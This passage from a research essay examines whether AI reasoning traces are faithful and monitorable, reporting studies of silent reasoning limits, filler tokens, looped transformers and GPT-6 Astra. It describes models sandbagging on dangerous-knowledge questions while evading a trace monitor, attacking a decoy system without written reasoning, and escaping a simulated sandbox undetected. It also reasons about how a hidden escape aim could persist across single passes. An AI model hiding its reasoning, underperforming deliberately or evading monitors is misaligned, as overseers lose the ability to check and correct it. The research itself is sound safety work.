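If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.33, because it removes a third of the errors. For OLMo-3, the gain stayed flat or fell between the first pretraining checkpoint and the finished base model, then rose through later training. It reached 0.34 in the largest reasoning version after extended reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Dhoot's result, because an explanation can reveal how a model weighs age and blood pressure and still omit an answer key that the model copied.

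According to Ericsson and Simon's summary, Nisbett and Wilson found that people explained their own behavior no more accurately than observers did. Mayne and colleagues ran a comparable test on models. If models only repeat what people would generally say, another model's explanation of the same decision should be as useful as the model's own. But the model's own explanation was better in all five model families they tested, by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points of gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.5% with those of other models.

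A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But the other model's explanations provided most of the benefit, roughly as we would expect if explanations consist largely of common ideas about what matters in a diagnosis. This result could also mean that different models decide in similar ways.

People often avoid admitting to prejudice. If models had copied this reluctance, their explanations should be worst where sex or race affects their decisions. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting important considerations into words. In one of the exceptions, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether its car would kill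 four men or four women. It let the car continue into the men and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

### Unfaithful reasoning without human text

If unfaithful reasoning came only from human habits, a model that had never read human writing would not show it. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers from scratch only on arithmetic. Each example contained a problem, one written step and an answer, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 97. For instance, the problem 2 × 9 − 19 had the step 18 − 19 and the answer 96.

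The researchers then replaced some of the problems and some of the written steps with random numbers, but kept the answers correct. If they corrupt 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, a network that works from the written step will get about 90% of the answers right, while one that ignores the step and solves the original problem will get about 99% right. Training to predict the next token therefore favors ignoring the step, even though the network still has to write one.

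Networks trained at these levels first used the written step, then became uncertain whenever it disagreed with the problem, and finally learned to ignore it and answer from the problem alone. They learned this without preference training or a reward. Networks trained with fewer errors in the steps continued to rely on them, even when there were no errors and skipping the step would have worked just as well. Wang and colleagues think this is because one subtraction is easier to learn than a multiplication followed by a subtraction. When they made the original problem harder, networks kept using the written step at higher error rates.

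This suggests that pretraining could also teach unfaithful reasoning without the model copying human self-deception. Human solutions often contain mistakes and skip steps but still reach the correct answer. A network that learns from enough of them may come to treat written steps as unreliable and find the answer some other way. Wang and colleagues did not test this on ordinary language.

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, also trained transformers from scratch, but on correct traces. The models had to compare or sort invented entities by attributes such as height, and write out the relevant values before answering. The researchers measured how often a model gave a correct answer after an incorrect trace. Such cases appeared partway through training, when models had found shortcuts to the answer, and later disappeared. On harder tasks they were more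 common and persisted for longer.

The order is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues saw in their noisier data, where unfaithful reasoning came last. Much of the difference is probably due to the quality of the written steps, because a model benefits less from ignoring steps that are always right. But Pengmei and colleagues measured only whether traces were correct. The gap would also close if a model learned to write perfect traces but got its answers another way.

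These experiments used toy tasks and small networks, so they are weak evidence about how much of a large model's unfaithfulness arises this way. They do show that unfaithfulness can develop without human prose or preference training.

### Habits learned from other models

A model can also inherit habits from another model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the developers of OLMo-3 fine-tuned its reasoning version on about 2.3 million traces written by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training on such traces could pass on the effects of any rewards applied to them, such as DeepSeek's language and safety rewards for R1, even if the new model's developer never scores a trace. Redwood Research's concern about OpenAI training on its earlier models' outputs is an example of this problem.

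A model could also learn candor from its teachers in the same way. Dhoot found the least concealment right after fine-tuning, and R1, one of the two teachers, often mentions hints. The 0.43 figure may therefore partly reflect what OLMo-3 copied from its teachers. The OLMo-3 results don't establish this, because orderly traces alone would have removed most of the base model's formatting failures. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning copies of one base model on equally orderly traces that differ only in how often they disclose hints.

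Pretraining data can also include reasoning traces written by models, which makes it harder to tell what a base model learned from human writing. Mayne and colleagues note that OLMo-3's developers included reasoning traces in a late stage of pretraining, so its base model learned from model-written text as well as human writing. The same is probably true of any recent model whose pretraining text includes much of the current web.

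### An experiment to separate the causes

To isolate the effect of human text, researchers would have to vary that text and hold the rest of training constant. They could pretrain two copies of a network on text without model-written traces, one with ordinary explanations and the other with the same explanations rewritten to include what had led to each answer, such as failed attempts and answers the author looked up. Both copies would then undergo identical reinforcement learning on outcomes, with no preference training and no traces from other models. If the second copy disclosed more hints from the start and still did so after reinforcement learning, the difference would come from the pretraining text. If both ended up disclosing equally few, later training would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then test preference training and imitation of another model's traces by adding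 them, one at a time, to further copies.

The researchers would also need a measure that does not depend on whether a base model can write an orderly trace. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies whether summaries are faithful to their source documents, offers a useful method. It takes a fixed set of summaries and measures how strongly each checkpoint favors the faithful or unfaithful ones. For hint tests, the set could consist of paired traces of equal length that reach the same planted answer, one mentioning the hint and one omitting it. For each checkpoint, researchers would calculate:

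preference for silence = log(probability of the silent trace) − log(probability of the candid trace)

If this preference were already strong in the base model and changed little afterwards, that would support the view that it came from pretraining, whereas a jump from near zero after preference training would support a later cause. The pairs should include traces from models at several stages of training, because traces written only by the final model would favor that model's style.

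Researchers could run a cheaper version now. OLMo-3's developers have released six smaller models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or preference training. Hint tests on these models would show whether concealment appears without those two stages, although OLMo-3's pretraining data included reasoning traces, which would leave some doubt about the source of any concealment.

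## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Pretraining teaches a network to solve problems without writing out the steps, as well as to imitate explanations. When a web page gives 36 + 59 = 95 with no working, the network can predict the "95" reliably only if it computes the sum before it outputs that token. Authors often skip steps, so a network that predicts their text better has usually learned to do more of those steps internally. Shielding the reasoning trace doesn't affect these internal steps, because they produce no text to reward.

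### The limit on a single pass

Even when a layer looks back at earlier tokens, it can use only values from the layers below it. Each step of unwritten work that depends on the step before must therefore happen in a higher layer, and a network with 100 layers runs out after 100 such steps. Each written token gives it another run through the layers. If the model writes a trace of T tokens before its answer, then:

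longest chain of dependent steps = number of layers × (T + 1)

With 100 layers, that is 100 steps without a trace and 100,100 with a trace of 1,000 tokens.

Suppose a prompt lists the handovers of a parcel in scrambled order, such as "Mei gave it to Tom", and asks who has the parcel n handovers after Ana. A model with a trace can write down each name as it finds it, so each new name takes only one lookup and n can be as large as the list allows. Without a trace, the model has to find the first name in earlier layers, use it to find the second in later layers, and so on. If each lookup takes two layers, a 100-layer network can follow at most 50 handovers.

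A better method gets further with the same layers. The network can work on every name in the list at once, first finding who has the parcel two handovers after each person, then combining those results to cover four handovers, then eight. After r rounds:

links covered = 2^r

Five rounds cover 32 links and ten cover 1,024. The network still fails on chains beyond some length, but that length depends on the method it has learned as well as on its number of layers.

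William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, assuming its numbers have realistic precision. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, following a chain of arbitrary length is not one of those problems. They also showed that writing intermediate steps lets transformers solve more problems, and that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a 2024 paper by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve.

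These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so they establish that there is a bound on what a model can work out without writing it down, but not where that bound lies for a particular model. Shielding the trace does not reveal reasoning that fits within the bound. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts this in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that leaving the reasoning process unsupervised does not mean a model will write down bad tendencies that don't rely on the trace. Pachocki thinks it can let OpenAI monitor "exactly the capability increase from reasoning".

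### Measuring silent work in human time

To find out how much reasoning fits within the bound, researchers have to stop models from writing out their reasoning and see what they can still do. In their 2026 paper *Think Fast*, summarized in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related subjects such as scheming. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

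The researchers rated each question by how long an average person would need with a calculator, paper and pencil, but no AI. They had real solving times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it for estimates. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, and s describes how steeply the model's success rate falls as t increases. The model's no-CoT time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time.

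GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, and across all the models the horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days. Both figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 50 seconds to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5's horizon and 167 to 691 days for the doubling time. The trend held when the researchers used only questions with measured human times, and when they left out any single model.

Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a question is for a network, so they also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens. They had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times with a reasoning trace, and counted the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could answer, without writing out its reasoning, questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that token count had doubled every 437 days.

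Ward and colleagues compared their trend with METR's earlier finding that the horizon for software tasks done with a trace doubled every 182 days. They think the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most progress since then had come from written reasoning. This was good news for monitoring, since a monitor can read written reasoning.

They think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but is probably too little for complex long-term plans, such as deciding to fake good behavior during training. They measured what models could do silently, which is different from what models choose to leave unwritten. The true limit may be higher than their estimates, because reasoning models are not used to answering immediately.

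### GPT-6 Astra

The researchers extended their trend to predict a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed that in September 2026. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, members of the team tested Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, with about 29,000 questions in total. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of those benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
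|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule behind a grid puzzle (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Open-ended questions about strategic scheming | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. A large network should in principle be able to follow much longer chains, so GPT-5.5's lower score probably has more to do with how it learned to use its layers than with having too few.

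Part of the gap between the models may come from how they were tested. The researchers used a new prompt to tell Astra to answer in "immediate-recall mode", and GPT-5.5 might also have done better with it. But the prompt alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

Turning these scores into a time horizon is much harder. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and tests that a model has mastered can't show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the real short-answer results alone gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. That curve also implies that, without writing anything down, Astra would solve more than a quarter of tasks that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe.

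The researchers therefore invented ten more benchmarks, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. The estimate fell to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 minutes to an hour. Overall, they judge that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

One reader objected that the fitted curve does not predict complete failure on long tasks, and asked what other evidence there was for assuming it. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, and would presumably fail longer versions. That inference is reasonable for puzzles, but the number of invented benchmarks is still arbitrary. The researchers chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had mastered. With a single invented benchmark of 32-hour tasks, the middle estimate is 1.6 hours, and with twenty starting at one hour, it is 13 minutes. Leaving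 out the mastered benchmarks instead gives about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it removes the tests Astra did best on.

The estimate for an 80% success rate is much shorter and depends less on the invented tasks. Astra succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 1.5 minutes, or 1 minute if the researchers use only the real benchmarks. This figure may matter more for safety when a model has only one chance. A model that plans to steal its own weights without writing the plan down, and would be caught if it failed, can't rely on plans that work half the time.

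According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used competition mathematics alone and reached a similar 50% horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. In December, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported newer figures from the institute of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models it had tested before. In both sets of figures, Astra's horizon is several times longer than that of earlier models.

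At the old rate of one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 19 would have taken about 2.7 years, but GPT-5.5 and Astra were about five months apart. The intervals for the two models overlap, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but the scores on individual benchmarks leave little doubt that it was large.

Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about the danger. One argued that even four minutes is long enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes would be too short for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if AI companies were reasonably competent.

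A model can't carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing any of it down, because each step needs a higher layer than the last and the network has a limited number of layers. But it may not need a long chain to pursue a hidden aim. If it can conclude within a single pass that a file would be useful for an escape, it can reach the same conclusion again at the next token, and its earlier actions remain in the text to show its progress. The limit on layers therefore rules out long hidden calculations more clearly than it rules out a persistent hidden aim.

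### Meaningless tokens that help

The researchers also tested whether Astra could use text that contains no reasoning. They added filler to the prompt, a line of numbers counting up from 1, and still made the model answer immediately. With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose 12.4 percentage points from a baseline of 77.1%. Ten tokens added only 2.1 points, and increasing the filler from 500 to 1,000 tokens added nothing further.

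Counting from 1 to 500 contains no information about how to solve a mathematics problem. When filler like this improves a model's answer, the likely explanation is that each extra token gives the network another place to run its layers, so it can do more work in parallel. Filler does not allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because its tokens are fixed in advance and can't carry results back to the first layer. It should therefore help most with problems that split into parts the network can work on at the same time.

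The gains were uneven. Filler tokens added 3.7 points on graduate-level science and about 4 points on a test involving hash functions, but ten filler tokens lowered the score on one set of numerical questions about scheming by 14.2 points. The researchers called these tests quick and ran out of credits before finishing some of them.

The mathematics result means that a monitor cannot reliably use the length of a trace to measure how much of the model's work it reveals. Some of the benefit of a long trace could come from the extra tokens themselves, regardless of their content. Outcome reward would reinforce such a trace because it led to more correct answers, even if nobody scored its text. But Astra did not write the filler itself, so the experiment does not show that models use their own traces this way.

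### Running the same layers twice

Developers can also raise the bound by changing the network. Shortly before Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in part of the model. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, while a looped one sends the output of a later layer back to an earlier layer and runs those layers again before it writes anything. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model, looped twice, that might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer one. The looped model would need less memory and so cost less to run.

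In the parcel example, a second run through all 100 layers would let the network follow 100 links instead of 50. With the faster method, in which each round doubles the distance, twice as many rounds would square the number of links. Looping therefore lets a model do more work between written tokens, none of it visible to a monitor.

The reports alarmed many safety researchers, some of whom feared that Astra did most of its reasoning without writing it down. As Understanding AI reports, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth, meaning the longest chain of dependent calculations behind each token, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

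If the reply is accurate, Astra cannot reason at length between tokens. The reply is weaker evidence about how much looping contributed to Astra's longer time horizon. The comparison is with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol. The amount of silent work also doesn't have to grow in proportion to depth, as the faster method for the parcel problem shows. The cleanest way to measure looping's contribution would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with looping and one without.

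Critics worry more about future models. If a little looping makes models smarter and cheaper, developers have a commercial reason to use more of it, and each added loop raises the bound on how much a model can work out without writing it down. In the 2025 talk, Korbak listed a shift toward reasoning in the network's internal values as one of four threats to monitoring. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers around the start of October 2026. In a joint letter, the three wrote that companies relying on monitorability for safety "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". Korbak believes that raising such concerns led to the dismissal, while OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information.

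With unlimited looping, a model would no longer need its trace for any task, so shielding the trace would no longer be useful. Even if OpenAI always followed its rule against scoring traces, they could still omit the reasoning the model used.

### Why silent ability grows even without looping

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), published in November, measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve performance without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over the trace.

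The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which comes from the loss described earlier:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, meaning the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the forum writer draganover collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without a reasoning trace once fully trained. We would expect this if people often leave their working out of the text used for training, since predicting the result then means doing the work silently.

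The timing also fits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the perplexity figures OpenAI has published for its models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2. Before GPT-5.3, progress came mostly from reasoning models and other later training, which puts more work into the trace. Pretraining has been improving again since then, and Astra's jump in silent ability came during this period. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the pattern in the figures may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of text for the test.

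These correlations can't show how much of Astra's gain came from pretraining, because the models also differ in size, architecture and later training. But if pretraining is a major cause, the problem will be hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, while looping layers is optional. Shielding can't help, because it applies only to rewards used after pretraining. OpenAI's researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

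They also call their two measures imperfect. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their traces did no better at evading monitors. Measuring what a model can solve without a trace has a similar weakness, since the model may still write out its reasoning when allowed to.

### Astra as a test of shielding

OpenAI's policy is not to score reasoning traces, but Astra is much harder to monitor than its predecessor. This may be direct evidence that shielding is not sufficient, depending on why monitorability fell and whether Astra's traces were in fact shielded.

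OpenAI attributes most of the gap in monitorability between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty traces. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to do so.

When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, the monitorability gap largely closed in three tests, including one on sabotage and one on impossible coding tasks. It remained in two others, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which the patient's opinion could sway the model. In the health test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Unwritten computation can explain a missing trace more easily than a misleading one, so the fall in monitorability probably has more than one cause.

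Other tests in the system card show where the bound still holds. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a mathematics problem secretly while it worked on a software task, and to hide the answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did caught it every time. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which models needed their traces.

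Deliberately doing badly on a multiple-choice test requires much less work. When OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their traces caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra got wrong on purpose, but nearly all of those that GPT-5.6 Sol did.

In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. When the prompt merely mentioned that a monitor was reading the trace, Astra wrote far less, and it carried out some successful attacks without writing any trace, even at the highest reasoning settings. At least some of the attacks therefore did not depend on written reasoning. However, OpenAI ordered these attacks because Astra rarely attacked the decoy on its own.

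Less is public about Astra's training. Pachocki says OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". This describes an effort to follow a policy, but doesn't establish that no reward was based on Astra's traces. OpenAI had already broken the rule by accident with several earlier models. The system card's short section on training explains that Astra learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe what the graders could see.

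Pachocki also concedes that the boundary between reasoning and other output is becoming less clear. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Rewards on a message could easily affect the reasoning around it. This spillover, described earlier, could make traces less faithful even if developers follow the rule against optimizing them.

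Korbak, who was still at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the trace or the new architecture. Korbak was in a good position to know and later criticized the company openly, which makes the statement more credible. Indirect pressure is still a possible cause.

Astra is therefore strong evidence that shielding does not prevent a model from solving problems silently, but weaker evidence for another part of the thesis. Its ability to do so does not depend on whether its traces were shielded. Even if some rewards had accidentally applied to the traces, penalizing certain words would not teach a model to do half an hour's mathematics in one pass. Pressure to write shorter traces might encourage this ability, but such pressure need not depend on their content.

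The cause of Astra's loss of candor is less clear. Astra tends to write less down, and when a patient's opinion has swayed its answer, it gives reasons that look independent of that opinion. These changes could come from pretraining, outcome reward, spillover or an undetected mistake. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by publishing an audit of what each grader saw during Astra's training, like the one it carried out for earlier models. If the audit found that no grader saw the reasoning traces, Astra would provide the best available example of shielded traces becoming much less informative.

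The decline has continued since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitors in some tests, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it could not plan an attack without writing the plan down therefore needs measurements for each new model.

### Beyond one company

The UK AI Security Institute's trends report, published on December 2, 2026, puts Astra in a wider context. In May, the institute had predicted that the basis for oversight would weaken unless developers intervened, and Taylor and colleagues had since been tracking the properties that make models monitorable. They found that recent models have longer time horizons and more control over the content of their traces, although they have less control when a trace is very long.

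The institute also tested monitors that see only a model's actions, which would remain available if traces became useless. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the most weakly protected version of the sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

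OpenAI's results seem to show the opposite, because monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tests involved different models and tasks, and some of the improvement had little to do with openness. In one sabotage test, Astra scored better because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than its predecessor.

The most complicated escapes in the institute's tests were the easiest to catch, and the monitor detected nearly all of them. Complicated plans leave more evidence in a model's actions and are harder to carry out without written reasoning. Simple plans are difficult to catch from either the actions or the reasoning trace.

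## Does the written reasoning produce the answer or justify it?

A model that can work out an answer silently may still write a long trace before answering. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the answer depended on that trace.

Suppose a company asks a model whether to interview a job applicant. The trace mentions that the applicant once held a more senior post, concludes that they are overqualified, and recommends against an interview. At least three different things could have happened:

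- The model weighed the applicant's history as it wrote, and would have recommended an interview if the weighing had gone the other way. This is genuine working.
- The model had settled on "no" by the time it finished reading the application, and would have said no whatever it wrote. This is post-hoc rationalization.
- The applicant's name made the model slightly more likely to write "overqualified" than "experienced", and once it had written the word, the rest of the argument led to "no". Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call this nudged reasoning.

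In nudged reasoning the trace really does produce the answer, but the model doesn't disclose what tilted it. The earlier chemistry example, in which an answer key decided the choice of approximation, was like this. Hint tests can't separate nudging from rationalization, since the model leaves out the hint in both. Researchers can try to separate them by changing the trace and the hidden influence independently:

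| | Remove the trace | Keep the trace, remove the hidden influence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine working | The answer often changes | There is no hidden influence to remove |
| Post-hoc rationalization | The answer stays the same | The answer may change back |
| Nudged reasoning | The answer often changes | The answer stays tilted |

Real results are rarely this clear. For example, a rationalization may persuade a model that is given it without the influence that produced it.

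### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the tests that many later studies build on. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chatbot before developers began releasing reasoning models. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets after writing a reasoning trace that averaged four sentences.

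First, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the chatbot answer immediately, much as Yu and colleagues later did. They also had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and let the chatbot continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, and the chatbot had to find the share of the population that owned at least four. It correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the chatbot calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using its working on this question.

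The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
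| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chatbot's answers depended heavily on its trace for algebra and almost not at all for easy science. But depending on the trace did not always make the answers much more accurate. On logic questions, the trace changed many answers but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

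Two further tests checked whether a trace could help for reasons other than its visible content. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra tokens alone did not explain its benefit. That result may not hold for newer models, since filler text raised GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score. Rewording the trace left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the chatbot's choice of words did not carry useful hidden information.

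Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning changed answers less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. This is probably because a model that can produce the answer without a trace has little need for one.

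These tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace, and Lanham and colleagues do not equate that with faithfulness. They had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer a cheaper version of the cutting test that uses the model's own probabilities. They record the probability of the model's answer after its trace, then tell the model not to think and record the probability of the same answer again:

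necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without)

If the probability falls from 0.9 with the trace to 0.1 without it, necessity is 0.91. But if it falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, necessity is still 0.83, even though the model would nearly always give the same answer without a trace. Because the score is hard to interpret alone, Liu and colleagues compare it with that of a healthy version of the same model. They also swap in a trace of equal length from an unrelated task to test whether the answer depends on the trace's content or only on its presence.

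Liu and colleagues attribute post-hoc rationalization to outcome reward, which doesn't require the answer to depend on the trace.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

One objection to the cutting test is that confirming a first guess can be useful. Suppose a model's first guess is right 90% of the time, and its trace corrects half of the wrong guesses without changing any right ones. The trace then changes only 5% of answers, so the model appears to be rationalizing in the other 95%, even though the trace has halved the error rate from 10% to 5%.

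*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of checking by measuring a model's confidence in its final answer after every step of the trace. If the trace only justifies a settled answer, confidence should stay flat, but if the model is considering alternatives, confidence should change along the way, even if it ends up where it started.

The study tested eight open models, mostly on common-sense and analytical questions where earlier research had found little benefit from a reasoning trace. Ordinary chatbots changed their initial answer 25% of the time, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the traces of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs 65% of the time. The chatbots' confidence stayed mostly flat except on hard science questions. Of the two models trained by reinforcement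 learning, Qwen3-32B often followed the same pattern as the chatbots, while QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its final answer stayed the same.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added hints. In some distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the hint still raised confidence in the hinted answer step by step, as we would expect if the hint had nudged the reasoning. In models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in the hinted answer started high and stayed flat, even when the trace acknowledged the hint. Whether a trace acknowledges a hint therefore doesn't show whether the trace influenced the answer.

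### Reading the answer before the trace begins

A more direct method is to look for a settled answer inside the network before the model writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) did this with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chatbots, which have 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The chatbots answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

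The researchers recorded the network's activations at the last token before the trace. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

answer direction = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

To predict the answer to a new question, they checked how closely its activations pointed along this direction. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, were:

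| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace | Correct answers that changed without the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Judging social behavior | 90% | 89% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Judging sports sentences | 78% | 89% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 | 20% |

The researchers could predict the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where the trace hardly affected accuracy, but in the smaller models, AUC on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78. This fits the idea that a model settles on its answer early for easy questions and works out the answer to harder ones in the trace.

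But the sports result shows that an answer can be predictable from the start and still change. The researchers could predict the answers well, yet about half of the correct ones changed when they replaced the trace with dots. The activations may encode a tentative answer that is usually right, while the model still needs the trace to act on it. Even on anachronisms, where removing the trace changed almost nothing, substituting a misleading trace changed 52% to 78% of answers across the five models.

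To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding an unrelated direction at equal strength. Sometimes the model then invented facts to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated correct facts but drew the opposite conclusion from the one they supported.

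These reversals suggest rationalization, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers kept pushing while the model produced the final answer, so they may have changed that answer directly. The push may also have damaged the model's reasoning in general. An AI judge classified a sample of 200 altered traces and found that 108 both contained false statements and failed to support their conclusion.

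The only reasoning model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, behaved differently. AUC exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and pushing along the answer direction had little effect on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models decide more of the answer in the trace. Results from one small model can't establish this, and pushing may have had little effect because the method doesn't suit such models.

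### How difficulty changes the role of the trace

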